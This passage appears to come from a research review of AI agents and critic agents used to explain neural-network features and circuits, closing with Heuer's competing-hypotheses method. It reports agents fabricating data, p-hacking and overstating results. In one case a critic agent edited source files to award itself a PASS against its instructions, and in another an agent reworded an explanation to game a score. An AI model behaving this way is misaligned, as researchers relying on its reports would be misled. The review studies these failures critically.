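Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give three reasons for using several agents. First, FeatureFinder can start from an open request such as "find safety-relevant features", while a single agent would need to be told which feature to explain. This isn't a strong reason, since a single agent could call the same search program. Second, each sub-agent gets a short, clean context, which fits Tran and Kiela's expectation that several agents catch up with a single agent when the context is long or noisy. Third, separate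 parts are easier to audit and replace. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't report a comparison with a single agent that has the same tools.

FeatureFinder runs groups of prompts through the model, clusters them by their activations, and uses statistical tests to find features that respond more to one group than to the others. For five language families, it returned 8,353 candidate features, and a language model acting as judge kept 69 of them. In a separate test on a small model trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that human researchers had linked to closing quotation marks.

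FeatureExplainer then takes one feature and works in a loop:

1. It starts with one or more hypotheses, which may come from the user, from an existing label or from the top activating texts.
2. For each hypothesis it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't.
3. It runs the prompts through the model and scores every hypothesis on seven metrics.
4. It ranks the hypotheses by their average position across the metrics, looks at where the best ones are weak, and writes revised versions.

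| Metric | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | Can a language model use the explanation to pick out the activating texts? |
| Fuzzing F1 | Does a language model agree that highlighted words caused the activation? |
| Surprisal AUROC | Does a language model rate activating texts as a better fit to the explanation than controls? |
| Embedding similarity | Is the explanation closer in meaning to activating texts than to controls? |
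| p-value | Is the difference in activation between positives and controls statistically significant? |
| Cohen's d | How large is that difference? |
| Judge coherence | How well does a language model think the explanation fits the top examples? |

The metrics vary in quality. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define the fuzzing score using randomly highlighted words, and the explanation gets credit whenever the judge labels those words as the cause of the activation, which favours vague explanations. Steering, which means changing the feature's activation and observing the output, is optional and doesn't count towards the ranking by default.

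One of their case studies is a feature with the one-shot label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The label omitted that the activating texts were in informal French. All four refined hypotheses included the French, which was an improvement, but all four also described discussions of technology, so they were hardly rivals. A sentence of informal French about cooking would have tested whether the technology mattered. The agent of Haklay and colleagues also produced hypotheses that were hardly rivals when it had to write three to five.

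The scores in this case were also noisy. Two of the refined hypotheses were worded almost identically, one about French "colloquial expressions" and the other about French "colloquial phrases". The first had a Cohen's d of 1.39, but the second had −0.72, which means the feature activated more on the controls than on the prompts that should have activated it. Such a large difference between such similar hypotheses probably comes from the test prompts.

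When two different hypotheses score about equally well, InterpAgent reports that the feature has more than one meaning. It did this for a feature that might respond to code and equations or to medical research terms. The feature may have both meanings, but a tie can also occur because the tests were too weak to tell the hypotheses apart. In this case, the tests of the code hypothesis showed a very clear separation between positives and controls (d = 13.07), while those of the medical hypothesis fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064).

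### Does a refined label win more often than chance?

To measure the benefit of the loop, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando wrote a one-shot label for each feature, ran up to four rounds of refinement with the same model, and checked which hypothesis ranked first.

| Model | Features | One-shot label first | Any refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
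| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They read this as a consistent improvement, but the comparison is between one unrefined label and as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refined label would score highest 80% of the time. Gemini is at that level, Claude is above it by two features out of 60, and GPT-4o mini is well below it.

The 80% figure is an upper estimate, because refined labels that are near-copies of each other may have correlated scores. If all the refined labels always scored the same, chance would be 50%. So the table isn't good evidence that refinement works, but it doesn't show that refinement is useless either. Comparing the one-shot label directly with the final hypothesis on new prompts would be much more informative.

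No ablation separates the effect of keeping rival hypotheses from the effect of the extra iterations. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent made 13 model calls and used 16,867 tokens per feature, while the one-shot label took one call and 727 tokens. The cost is trivial at $0.006 per feature, but the difference in calls and tokens still makes the comparison unfair. A fair test would include an agent that revises a single hypothesis with the same number of calls and test prompts, and another that writes 13 independent labels and keeps the best.

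### Refinement without rivals

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed *NeuronScope* for neurons with several unrelated meanings. It refines explanations through iteration alone. One agent writes broad explanations, a second splits them into single conditions, a clustering step merges the duplicates, and a last agent rewrites a representative explanation from each cluster. The last agent sees how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations. It writes eight candidates in each of up to five rounds and keeps the best.

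The explanations NeuronScope keeps are not rivals either. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the final list included plus signs that mark added lines in code and "#" signs that start Python comments. The neuron can respond to both, so evidence for one explanation doesn't count against the other.

In the main numerical comparison, adding the final rewriting to NeuronScope raised the correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.47 to 0.55, averaged over twelve layers in three models. The number of explanations per neuron stayed the same, so the whole gain came from rewriting and selection. SAGE's gain in predictive accuracy is about as large, though it involves different units and a different baseline. The similarity makes it plausible that feedback from activations explains much of SAGE's gain too.

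*Multi-shot AutoInterp* supports the same reading. Its agents form hypotheses, test them on new sequences and revise their explanations based on the activations. On SAE features that are hard to interpret, their prediction accuracy was 7.7% higher than that of existing methods. They also found that a seemingly opaque feature responds to words expressing conceptual parallelism. The paper attributes the improvement to interaction with the feature, not to competition between hypotheses.

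### An agent that didn't beat Delphi

In a report on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne first looked at how one-shot explanations fail. They checked Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and judged that 19 (38%) failed.

- Seven had the wrong scope, usually too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was really about what the model would write next.
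- Two were factually wrong. One feature responds to tokens ending in "u", but Delphi's explanation was "short substrings".
- Three were unclear or far too long. One used 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14.

Their agent had tools for each kind of failure. It could write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, compare pairs that differ in only one element, try to disprove its own hypothesis, and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agent and also wrote and scored the explanations.

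They then compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. Detection tests whether a model can use the explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature, and fuzzing tests the same for individual words.

| Method | Features won | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 13 | 83.8% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
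| Agent | 13 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 1 | 67.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

The agent roughly matched Delphi and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It gave better explanations for some features where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scores have a ceiling and penalize careful explanations. One expert wrote that a feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better, although the experts wrote them to meet the same criteria the pair used to judge quality. Still, it is hard to believe that experts with more tools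 understood 26 of the 27 features less well than an automated method did.

Other research casts doubt on automated interpretability scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

For opposing roles, the agent's behaviour matters more than its average score. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then stopped investigating and spent 45 attempts rephrasing its explanation to gain 2%. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed the features that affect the output, because steering didn't improve the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi. An agent that has every tool for attacking its own hypothesis can still neglect them if the score doesn't reward their use. A separate sub-agent with the same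 target would probably neglect them too.

One remedy is to score the missing kind of explanation directly. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a pipeline that produces separate hypotheses about what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, and checks the second kind against the words that become more likely when the feature is turned up. These two kinds of hypothesis aren't rivals, since a feature can have both a cause and an effect.

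### One label for many features

Even an accurate explanation may not be specific to its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

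McCann also measured how much a label narrows down the choice. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information, and the label supplies 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

Some of this sharing is harmless, because the features come from two models and many layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several places. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared more often but didn't test them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) provides some evidence. In its comparison of 2,000 features in Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia's labels tended to be broader than the new method's, including for features whose directions were far apart.

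Detection scores can't reveal a collision, because they test each feature separately. If "plural nouns" predicts well when a feature activates, it gets a high score, even if it would do equally well for 100 others. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature $f$ with $k$ similar features $g$:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Here $t^+$ is a text that activates $f$ but not $g$, $t^-$ is a text that activates $g$ but not $f$, and $J$ is a judge's estimate of whether $f$ will activate, based on the explanation of $f$. An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score.

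The same problem limits what a rival explanation can contribute. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" features activate mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. Suppose one sub-agent explains one of the algebra features as "plural nouns" and another explains it as "plural nouns in algebra". If the test compares algebra texts that activate the feature with random texts that contain few plurals, both explanations will do well and the rival will add nothing. Testing the sentence "The farmers sold their horses" would distinguish them, because only the broader explanation predicts that the feature will activate on it.

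Obvious test words sometimes fail to distinguish between rival explanations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports on five features from one SAE whose descriptions all concern coffee but differ in detail. Words chosen to fit one description generally activated all five features, so the activations didn't support the distinctions the descriptions suggested.

### Reasoning or just the word "wait"

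A good test of a rival explanation can overturn a popular conclusion. Researchers had labeled SAE features "reasoning features" when they activated more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) considered a simpler explanation, that these features respond to words such as "wait" and "let", which are common in reasoning.

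Both explanations predict activation on reasoning texts, so Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's strongest words into texts that contain no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. A language model then wrote counterexamples for the remaining features they analysed. Some imitated the style of reasoning without containing any, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and others kept the reasoning but changed the wording. No feature met all of their criteria for genuine reasoning.

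Their criteria are strict, and they classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting the words, which raises the count. They also don't claim that the models lack reasoning, only that single SAE features may capture the words that go with it. But the experiment starts with two explanations that lead to different predictions and builds the test around the difference, which most of the multi-explanation agents don't do. The researchers supplied the rival explanation, so it's unclear whether a sub-agent would have thought of it.

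## Critic agents that check interpretability research

Most of the agents that explain circuits and features also judge their own experiments, and HyVE was weak at designing tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong. Several research groups have added a second agent that looks for errors in the first agent's work. These critics find real errors, but a critic raises reliability only if it rejects wrong conclusions more often than right ones. Hardly anyone has measured that for explanations of neural networks.

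### Three kinds of over-optimism

An agent that writes software can run a test suite to find out whether it has succeeded. Research has no such check, so the agent has to decide for itself when an experiment is finished and whether to believe the result. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used agents in its own research for several months in 2025 and found them biased towards optimism. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes three forms of the bias:

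- **Shortcutting.** The agent cuts corners to deliver a result. For example, when it can't download a dataset, it invents data and plots the trend it would have expected.
- **P-hacking.** The agent presents a negative result as a positive one. It might call an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) a "meaningful signal", or build its write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked.
- **"Eureka"-ing.** The agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough, such as an accuracy of 100% that it accepts at face value.

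Goodfire responded with three kinds of critic. One reviews the finished experiment and lists errors and weaknesses in the method. Another watches the agent at work and intervenes when it detects a shortcut. The third is a separate model that a researcher can chat with about an ongoing session. In one such chat, GPT-5 read the transcript of a session by Claude Sonnet 4 and found an error in the experiment's code.

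Goodfire gives an example of each critic but reports no measured effect. We can't infer from one caught error how many others the critic missed, or how often it objected to correct work.

The three biases also require different evidence to detect. A critic that reads only the final report can see that an F1 score of 0.5 is weak. It might suspect a perfect score, but it can't find the bug behind it or tell that the agent invented the data. To catch those errors it needs the code, and sometimes it has to rerun the experiment.

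### A critic that reruns the experiment

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a critic system that checks finished interpretability research. It receives the plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and the report. Several agents, all running on Claude Code, then work through a checklist and mark each item PASS or FAIL.

| Part of the checklist | What the agents check |
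|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Does the code follow the plan? Is the effect more than negligible? Does the report justify its choices and state its uncertainty? |
| Instruction following | Do the goal and method match the request? Do tests confirm the supposed function of every circuit component? |
| Execution | Does each block of code run, compute what the report describes, avoid repetition and serve the goal? |
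| Replication | Can another agent redo the work from the plan and code? Are its numbers within 5% of the original, and does it reach the same conclusions? |
| Generalizability | Does the finding hold for at least one example in a new model and in new data? Does a new method work on a similar task? |

For the replication items, one agent redoes the experiments in a fresh session without access to the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. Another agent compares the new results with the original ones.

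Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs. A research agent produced 20 of them, ten by trying to reproduce known results such as the Mary-and-John circuit and ten by investigating open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from papers by human researchers. Experts marked the same checklist by hand, which took an average of 2.2 hours per output. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for each of the research agent's outputs and about an hour for each human repository.

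Some of the errors were serious. The research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis about the Mary-and-John circuit. A circuit that explains the behaviour should keep most of the model's logit difference when it runs by itself. The agent's circuit kept −4.2%, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. In an investigation of how a model handles unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The expert noted only that the justification was insufficient, while MechEvalAgent cited the number that contradicted the claim.

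The critic found other errors only by running the code. In one output, about how a model predicts acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. The corrected figure is better, so this wasn't p-hacking, but a reader of the report couldn't have known about the omission, and the expert missed it too.

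Experts also caught mistakes that the critic missed. One research agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as the average across a whole multilingual task, but that value came from the translation part alone.

### What 80% agreement is worth

The experts marked 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them (77%) and marked 51 more that the experts hadn't. Its overall agreement with the experts was above 80%.

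The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks, because most checklist items pass. If each failure is one item, MechEvalAgent disagreed with the experts 71 times (20 misses and 51 extra marks), and a critic that passed every item would have disagreed 87 times. That critic would catch none of the failures, so the 77% of failures that MechEvalAgent caught is a much better guide to what it can do.

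It is less clear how many of the 51 extra marks are real errors. Bai and colleagues describe them as issues that human reviewers missed. If all of them are real, the experts overlooked more than a third of the 138 known failures. If none are, 43% of MechEvalAgent's marks were false alarms. Probably some are real and some are not. The experts gave the critic's assessments an average rating above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that many of the marks are sound. But the experts and MechEvalAgent agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant, and most of that disagreement was about what the item meant. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives an average of 4.57 issues per project that only MechEvalAgent found, which would come to about 137 over 30 projects.

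The comparison relies on limited human marking. Three of the paper's authors did all the expert marking, and each output had only one marker. Experts often disagree about research, so a second marker for each output would have shown how much agreement to expect. The authors also rated the quality of their own system's assessments, and only for one of its three runs.

An item passes only if all three runs pass it, which inflates the number of failures. If each run wrongly failed 10% of good items and the errors were independent, this rule would wrongly fail 27% of them ($1 - 0.9^3$). The real inflation is smaller because the runs usually agreed. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, more items passed and agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

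The rule is strict because Claude Code was reluctant to give negative feedback and tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to award a PASS. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a PASS, although its instructions forbade edits. This is the same shortcutting that Goodfire described, but here the critic did it. Bai and colleagues mostly stopped it with stricter prompts and restrictions on file access.

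### When reading is enough

Bai and colleagues tested two weaker critics to find out what running the code contributed. One read only the final report, and the other could read the whole repository but not run anything. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, and both gave failing marks to far too many items.

Part of this drop comes from the questions, because a critic can't confirm from a report alone that the software still installs or that a second run gives the same numbers. A cautious critic that has to choose between PASS and FAIL will often choose FAIL. A "can't tell" option might have prevented many of these errors.

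The full system judged the consistency items without running code, and its agreement with the experts on most of these was between 90% and 100%. A critic that can see the recorded results can catch overstated conclusions, such as "strongly supports" for a result of −4.2%, by comparing each claim with its result. Rerunning the code is useful for finding errors in the data themselves.

Neither kind of check deals with the main difficulty in explaining a circuit, which is that several mechanisms can fit the same result. No item on the checklist asks for another explanation of the evidence. The ablation planned for HyVE's "fraction of x" network could run without errors and replicate perfectly without settling what the attention head does, so MechEvalAgent could pass that study, wrong explanation included. (Bai and colleagues mention that their critic seems to find more issues without a checklist,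 but they didn't measure this.)

They also don't report whether outputs that fail the checklist tend to have wrong answers. Ten of their outputs were attempts at problems with published solutions, so at least a rough comparison was possible. Without it, we know that the critic finds flaws in research but not that it distinguishes right conclusions from wrong ones.

### A verifier inside the research loop

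MechEvalAgent judges research after it is finished, while *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic during the research. The system has one agent that proposes hypotheses about how a model works, one that runs experiments, one that verifies the results and one that decides what to revise. Each works in its own context and passes files to the next.

The verification agent first checks that the data and metrics are sound and that every reported number comes from a completed experiment. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, the agent then tests whether the conclusion still holds with a different method, dataset or model. If the result isn't reliable, the work goes to the revising agent, which also gets an independent review from GPT-5.4. The revising agent sends the problem back to the hypothesis agent or the experiment agent, and the cycle repeats until the conclusion holds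 or the system reaches its limit on revisions.

Wang, Fang and colleagues tested the whole system on claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received a claim, but not the paper or its code, and had to design experiments to test the claim. Three human experts then scored the work.

| What the experts scored | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
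| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the result | 86.5% |

These scores are about 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code alone and 31 to 38 points higher than those of AI Scientist, an older system for automated research. Two language models that judged the same work also ranked Mechanist first, though by smaller margins.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verification agent, because Mechanist also has a library of 32 interpretability methods with instructions and working code, and a database of about 13,000 studies. Wang, Fang and colleagues found that removing the database made the hypotheses less varied, but they don't describe a similar test for the verification agent. Their examples suggest that the library contributed to the difference. When one claim called for a particular steering method, Mechanist used it and Claude Code substituted another. Mechanist also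 tuned the strength of its interventions on separate data, while Claude Code picked a fixed value.

One of Mechanist's discoveries shows what this type of verification can miss. The system studied how Pythia-1B, a small open model, keeps facts apart from people's beliefs. The model might be told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asked either what James believes or where the final really is (New Jersey). Removing one attention head cut accuracy on the belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Removing a different set of heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00. Removing random heads changed little, and Mechanist found similar heads in other models.

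Wang, Fang and colleagues conclude that models develop separate heads for their own beliefs and for those they attribute to others. But these numbers fit a simpler explanation equally well, because the answer to the belief question is a place named in the prompt, while the answer to the factual question has to come from memory. One head might copy place names from the prompt and the others recall facts, with no representation of belief. Changing the prompt to "James bought a house in Los Angeles" and asking where the final is could separate the two explanations. If the first head still pushes the model towards "Los Angeles", it is copying. Repeating the original experiment in a second model doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same result.

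The verifier checks whether a finding is robust, and this one is. A sub-agent would have had to come up with the rival explanation to find the weakness.

### The same agent with and without a critic

A proper test of a critic runs the same agent with and without it. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) did this in biology. The benchmark has 50 open-ended questions, such as how signalling molecules change in ageing muscle, about datasets from published single-cell studies. An agent called Biomni analyses the data and writes an answer. GPT-4o, a language model, compares the answer with the published finding and scores it from 1 to 5.

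They tried a critic at two stages. A plan critic comments on the agent's first plan, before any analysis. An end critic comments when the agent is about to finish, and can propose further work to fill gaps. The scores below are averages over three runs with two open models from 2025.

| Model | No critic | Plan critic | End critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 ± 0.05 | 1.92 ± 0.10 | 2.40 ± 0.08 |
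| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 ± 0.03 | 1.56 ± 0.08 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |

The end critic clearly helped GPT-OSS but either had no effect on Qwen or slightly hurt it. The "up to 22%" improvement in the abstract matches a single run. Over three runs, the improvement is 15%.

Panigrahi and colleagues also grouped the questions by the score each received without a critic. They found that the end critic mainly improved poor answers, but with Qwen it made good answers worse. I would expect part of that pattern even if the critic had no effect.

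An answer that did badly in one run partly because of bad luck will tend to do better in the next, and a lucky answer will tend to do worse. Comparing the agent's three runs without a critic with one another would show how much of the pattern is luck.

The end critic also gives the agent another round of analysis, and no version of the agent got that extra round without a critic. So the gain for GPT-OSS may come from the extra analysis rather than the criticism. However, the extra analysis can't fully explain the gain, since Qwen also got another round and didn't improve.

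The plan critic lowered the average for both models. This is a reason for caution about using a critic before an interpretability experiment, when a weak test takes the least work to fix. But this critic commented on a whole research plan before the agent had seen any results. A critic might do better at a much narrower task, such as asking which other mechanism predicts the same outcome of one patching experiment.

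### Judging an idea before there is evidence

Models have trouble making broad judgments about research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Most frontier models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%. Human researchers are estimated to score 77%.

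General ability doesn't seem to be enough to check interpretability research. Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

Two of the models' errors matter for critics. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

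Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as its overall score of 60%, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. That is worse than guessing. Rival explanations of one attention head also answer the same question, so a judge that prefers whichever sounds most responsive could pick the wrong one quite consistently.

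The human figure of 77% describes the easier cases, because the benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that a researcher judged with strong confidence after discussion and whose scores were far apart. The "right" answer is that one researcher's preference, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Before any filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, and 49% after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgments made with strong confidence after the discussion.

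A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but more reasoning didn't reliably help the other models. A critic of a finished experiment also has an easier job than a judge of proposals, because it can compare the claims with data.

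### The arithmetic of a critic

Suppose an agent produces 100 hypotheses, of which 40 are right. A critic that rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones leaves 18 wrong and 32 right, which raises the share that are right from 40% to 64%. A critic that rejects half of each group leaves 30 wrong and 20 right, so it discards 20 correct hypotheses and the share that are right stays at 40%.

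In general, if a share $p$ of the hypotheses is right, and the critic rejects a share $a$ of the wrong ones and $b$ of the right ones, then

$$\frac{\text{right accepted}}{\text{wrong accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

The critic improves reliability only when $a$ is larger than $b$, regardless of how many objections it raises in total. A devil's advocate objects to everything, so its verdict can't be used as a filter.

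*SoundnessBench* (2026) gives measured values of $a$ and $b$ for a similar task, in which models judge whether research proposals are sound and experts supply the reference answers. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, rejected 5.4% of the unsound proposals and none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 25.6% of the sound ones. The last two rows of the table apply these rates to the same 100 imaginary hypotheses.

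| Critic | Wrong rejected | Right rejected | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Selective | 70% | 20% | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Indiscriminate | 50% | 50% | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Llama, standard prompt | 5.4% | 0% | 40 | 57 | 41% |
| Llama, aggressive prompt | 55.6% | 25.6% | 30 | 27 | 53% |

Telling this model to be harsh made it a better filter, but it also rejected ten correct hypotheses. A polite critic that approves almost everything is nearly useless, and Claude Code had a milder form of this problem in MechEvalAgent, where it rarely marked anything as failing.

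A critic can just as easily be too strict. More than 90% of the outputs that Bai and colleagues examined had at least one reproducibility failure. Rejecting every such output would have left at most two of the 30, and would hardly have separated the right conclusions from the wrong ones. A missing error bar and a circuit that prefers the wrong name both count as one FAIL, but only the second is a good reason to reject the explanation. The critic, or whoever reads its objections, has to judge how much each one matters.

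Adding a second critic helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the selective critic. If its errors are independent of the first critic's, it cuts the 18 wrong hypotheses to about 5 and the 32 right ones to about 26, for a reliability of 83%. If it makes exactly the same decisions as the first critic, reliability stays at 64%. Two instances of one model are likely to fall between these cases. This supports Goodfire's use of GPT-5 to check Claude, though a different model may still make many of the same mistakes.

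A critic can also send rejected work back instead of discarding it. The selective critic rejects 50 hypotheses. If the agent replaces them with 50 new ones, of which 40% are again right, and the critic filters those too, the total accepted is 48 right and 27 wrong. Reliability is still 64%, but the number of correct explanations rises from 32 to 48. This requires 50 more investigations. If the agent learns from the objections, the second batch should be better than the first, so specific criticism can help more than a plain verdict.

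### A critic needs its own evidence

How often a critic catches wrong conclusions depends on what it can measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from RNA design in *Auditing Discovery Claims*. Their program searched for RNA sequences that fold into a given shape, and it used a folding predictor to tell when it had succeeded. The program solved 43 of 60 targets according to that predictor, but only one when Chen and colleagues required three predictors to agree.

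Unanimity is a strict standard, and the predictors can be wrong too. But on the same 43 targets, a predictor that the program had never used confirmed only 2 of the program's designs and 26 of a conventional solver's. The program had largely learned to produce designs that its own predictor accepted, and a critic using that predictor would have approved all 43.

An agent that explains SAE features can keep rewording its explanation for a tiny gain in detection score, as one agent did. A critic that sees only the score would count this as an improvement, but a critic that writes new sentences and measures the feature's activation on them could check whether the explanation is any better.

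### The missing trial

None of these studies runs the same interpretability agent with and without a critic or devil's advocate on circuits whose function is known. HeurekaBench makes that comparison in biology. Khan and colleagues used circuits whose function is known, but they removed HyVE's tests instead of adding a critic.

Their 84 circuits would suit such a trial because the true role of every component is known. Both versions would need equal budgets, and the trial would have to measure final accuracy and count how many right and wrong explanations the critic rejected.

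Such a test would also need repeated runs. HyVE, using Claude, identified the overall task for 75% of the circuits. At that rate, the difference between two independent runs over 84 circuits has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. HyVE's entire validation step raised Claude's score on this measure by 10 points, so a single comparison could easily miss an equally large improvement from a critic. Either comparing the two versions circuit by circuit or running each version several times would narrow the margin.

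## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses tested on intelligence analysts

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure in which an intelligence analyst does the work of both an alternative-hypothesis generator and a critic. The analyst lists rival explanations, looks for evidence that separates them and tries to disprove each one. Official US and British handbooks recommend ACH, but in controlled trials it has improved the accuracy of people's conclusions little or not at all. Comparable trials have not yet been run on interpretability agents.

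### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, who devised ACH, spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer. In one of his last assignments, he taught how opposing intelligence services deceive, according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. He later published ACH in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of his articles.

In the chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes how analysts usually work. They pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. They don't notice that most of the same evidence would support other answers too. Few people can hold five hypotheses in mind and compare each new report with all of them, so Heuer has them do it on paper:

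1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Compare each item of evidence with every hypothesis before moving to the next item.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
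5. Try to disprove the hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is usually the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Heuer cites the failure of US intelligence to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests as an example of what ACH could prevent. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations, then asked whether they could expect to see any sign of a test if that were true. The argument has some force, but Heuer already knew that India had tested when he chose that hypothesis.

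### Evidence that fits every hypothesis

SAGE narrowed its explanation of one feature from contractions ending in "n't" to just "can't". Suppose an agent uses four sentences to test both of these hypotheses and a third, that the feature responds to inability in general. In this example matrix, a plus means that the result fits the hypothesis, and a minus means that it doesn't.

| Result | Any "n't" | Only "can't" | Inability in general |
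|---|---|---|---|
| "She can't swim" activates the feature | + | + | + |
| "She enjoys swimming" doesn't | + | + | + |
| "She won't swim" doesn't | − | + | + |
| "She is unable to swim" doesn't | + | + | − |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Only 'can't'" wins solely because of the last two sentences. The totals would be the same without the first two rows. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness. He calls evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses.

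Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, gives the exact condition. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and an item of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

If $E$ is equally probable under both hypotheses, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Evidence that doesn't help choose between the hypotheses on the list can still become useful if another is added. For example, if someone adds the hypothesis that the feature responds to any mention of swimming, the result for "She enjoys swimming" becomes useful because it counts against the new hypothesis and none of the others. This is why Heuer tells analysts to keep deleted items on a separate list.

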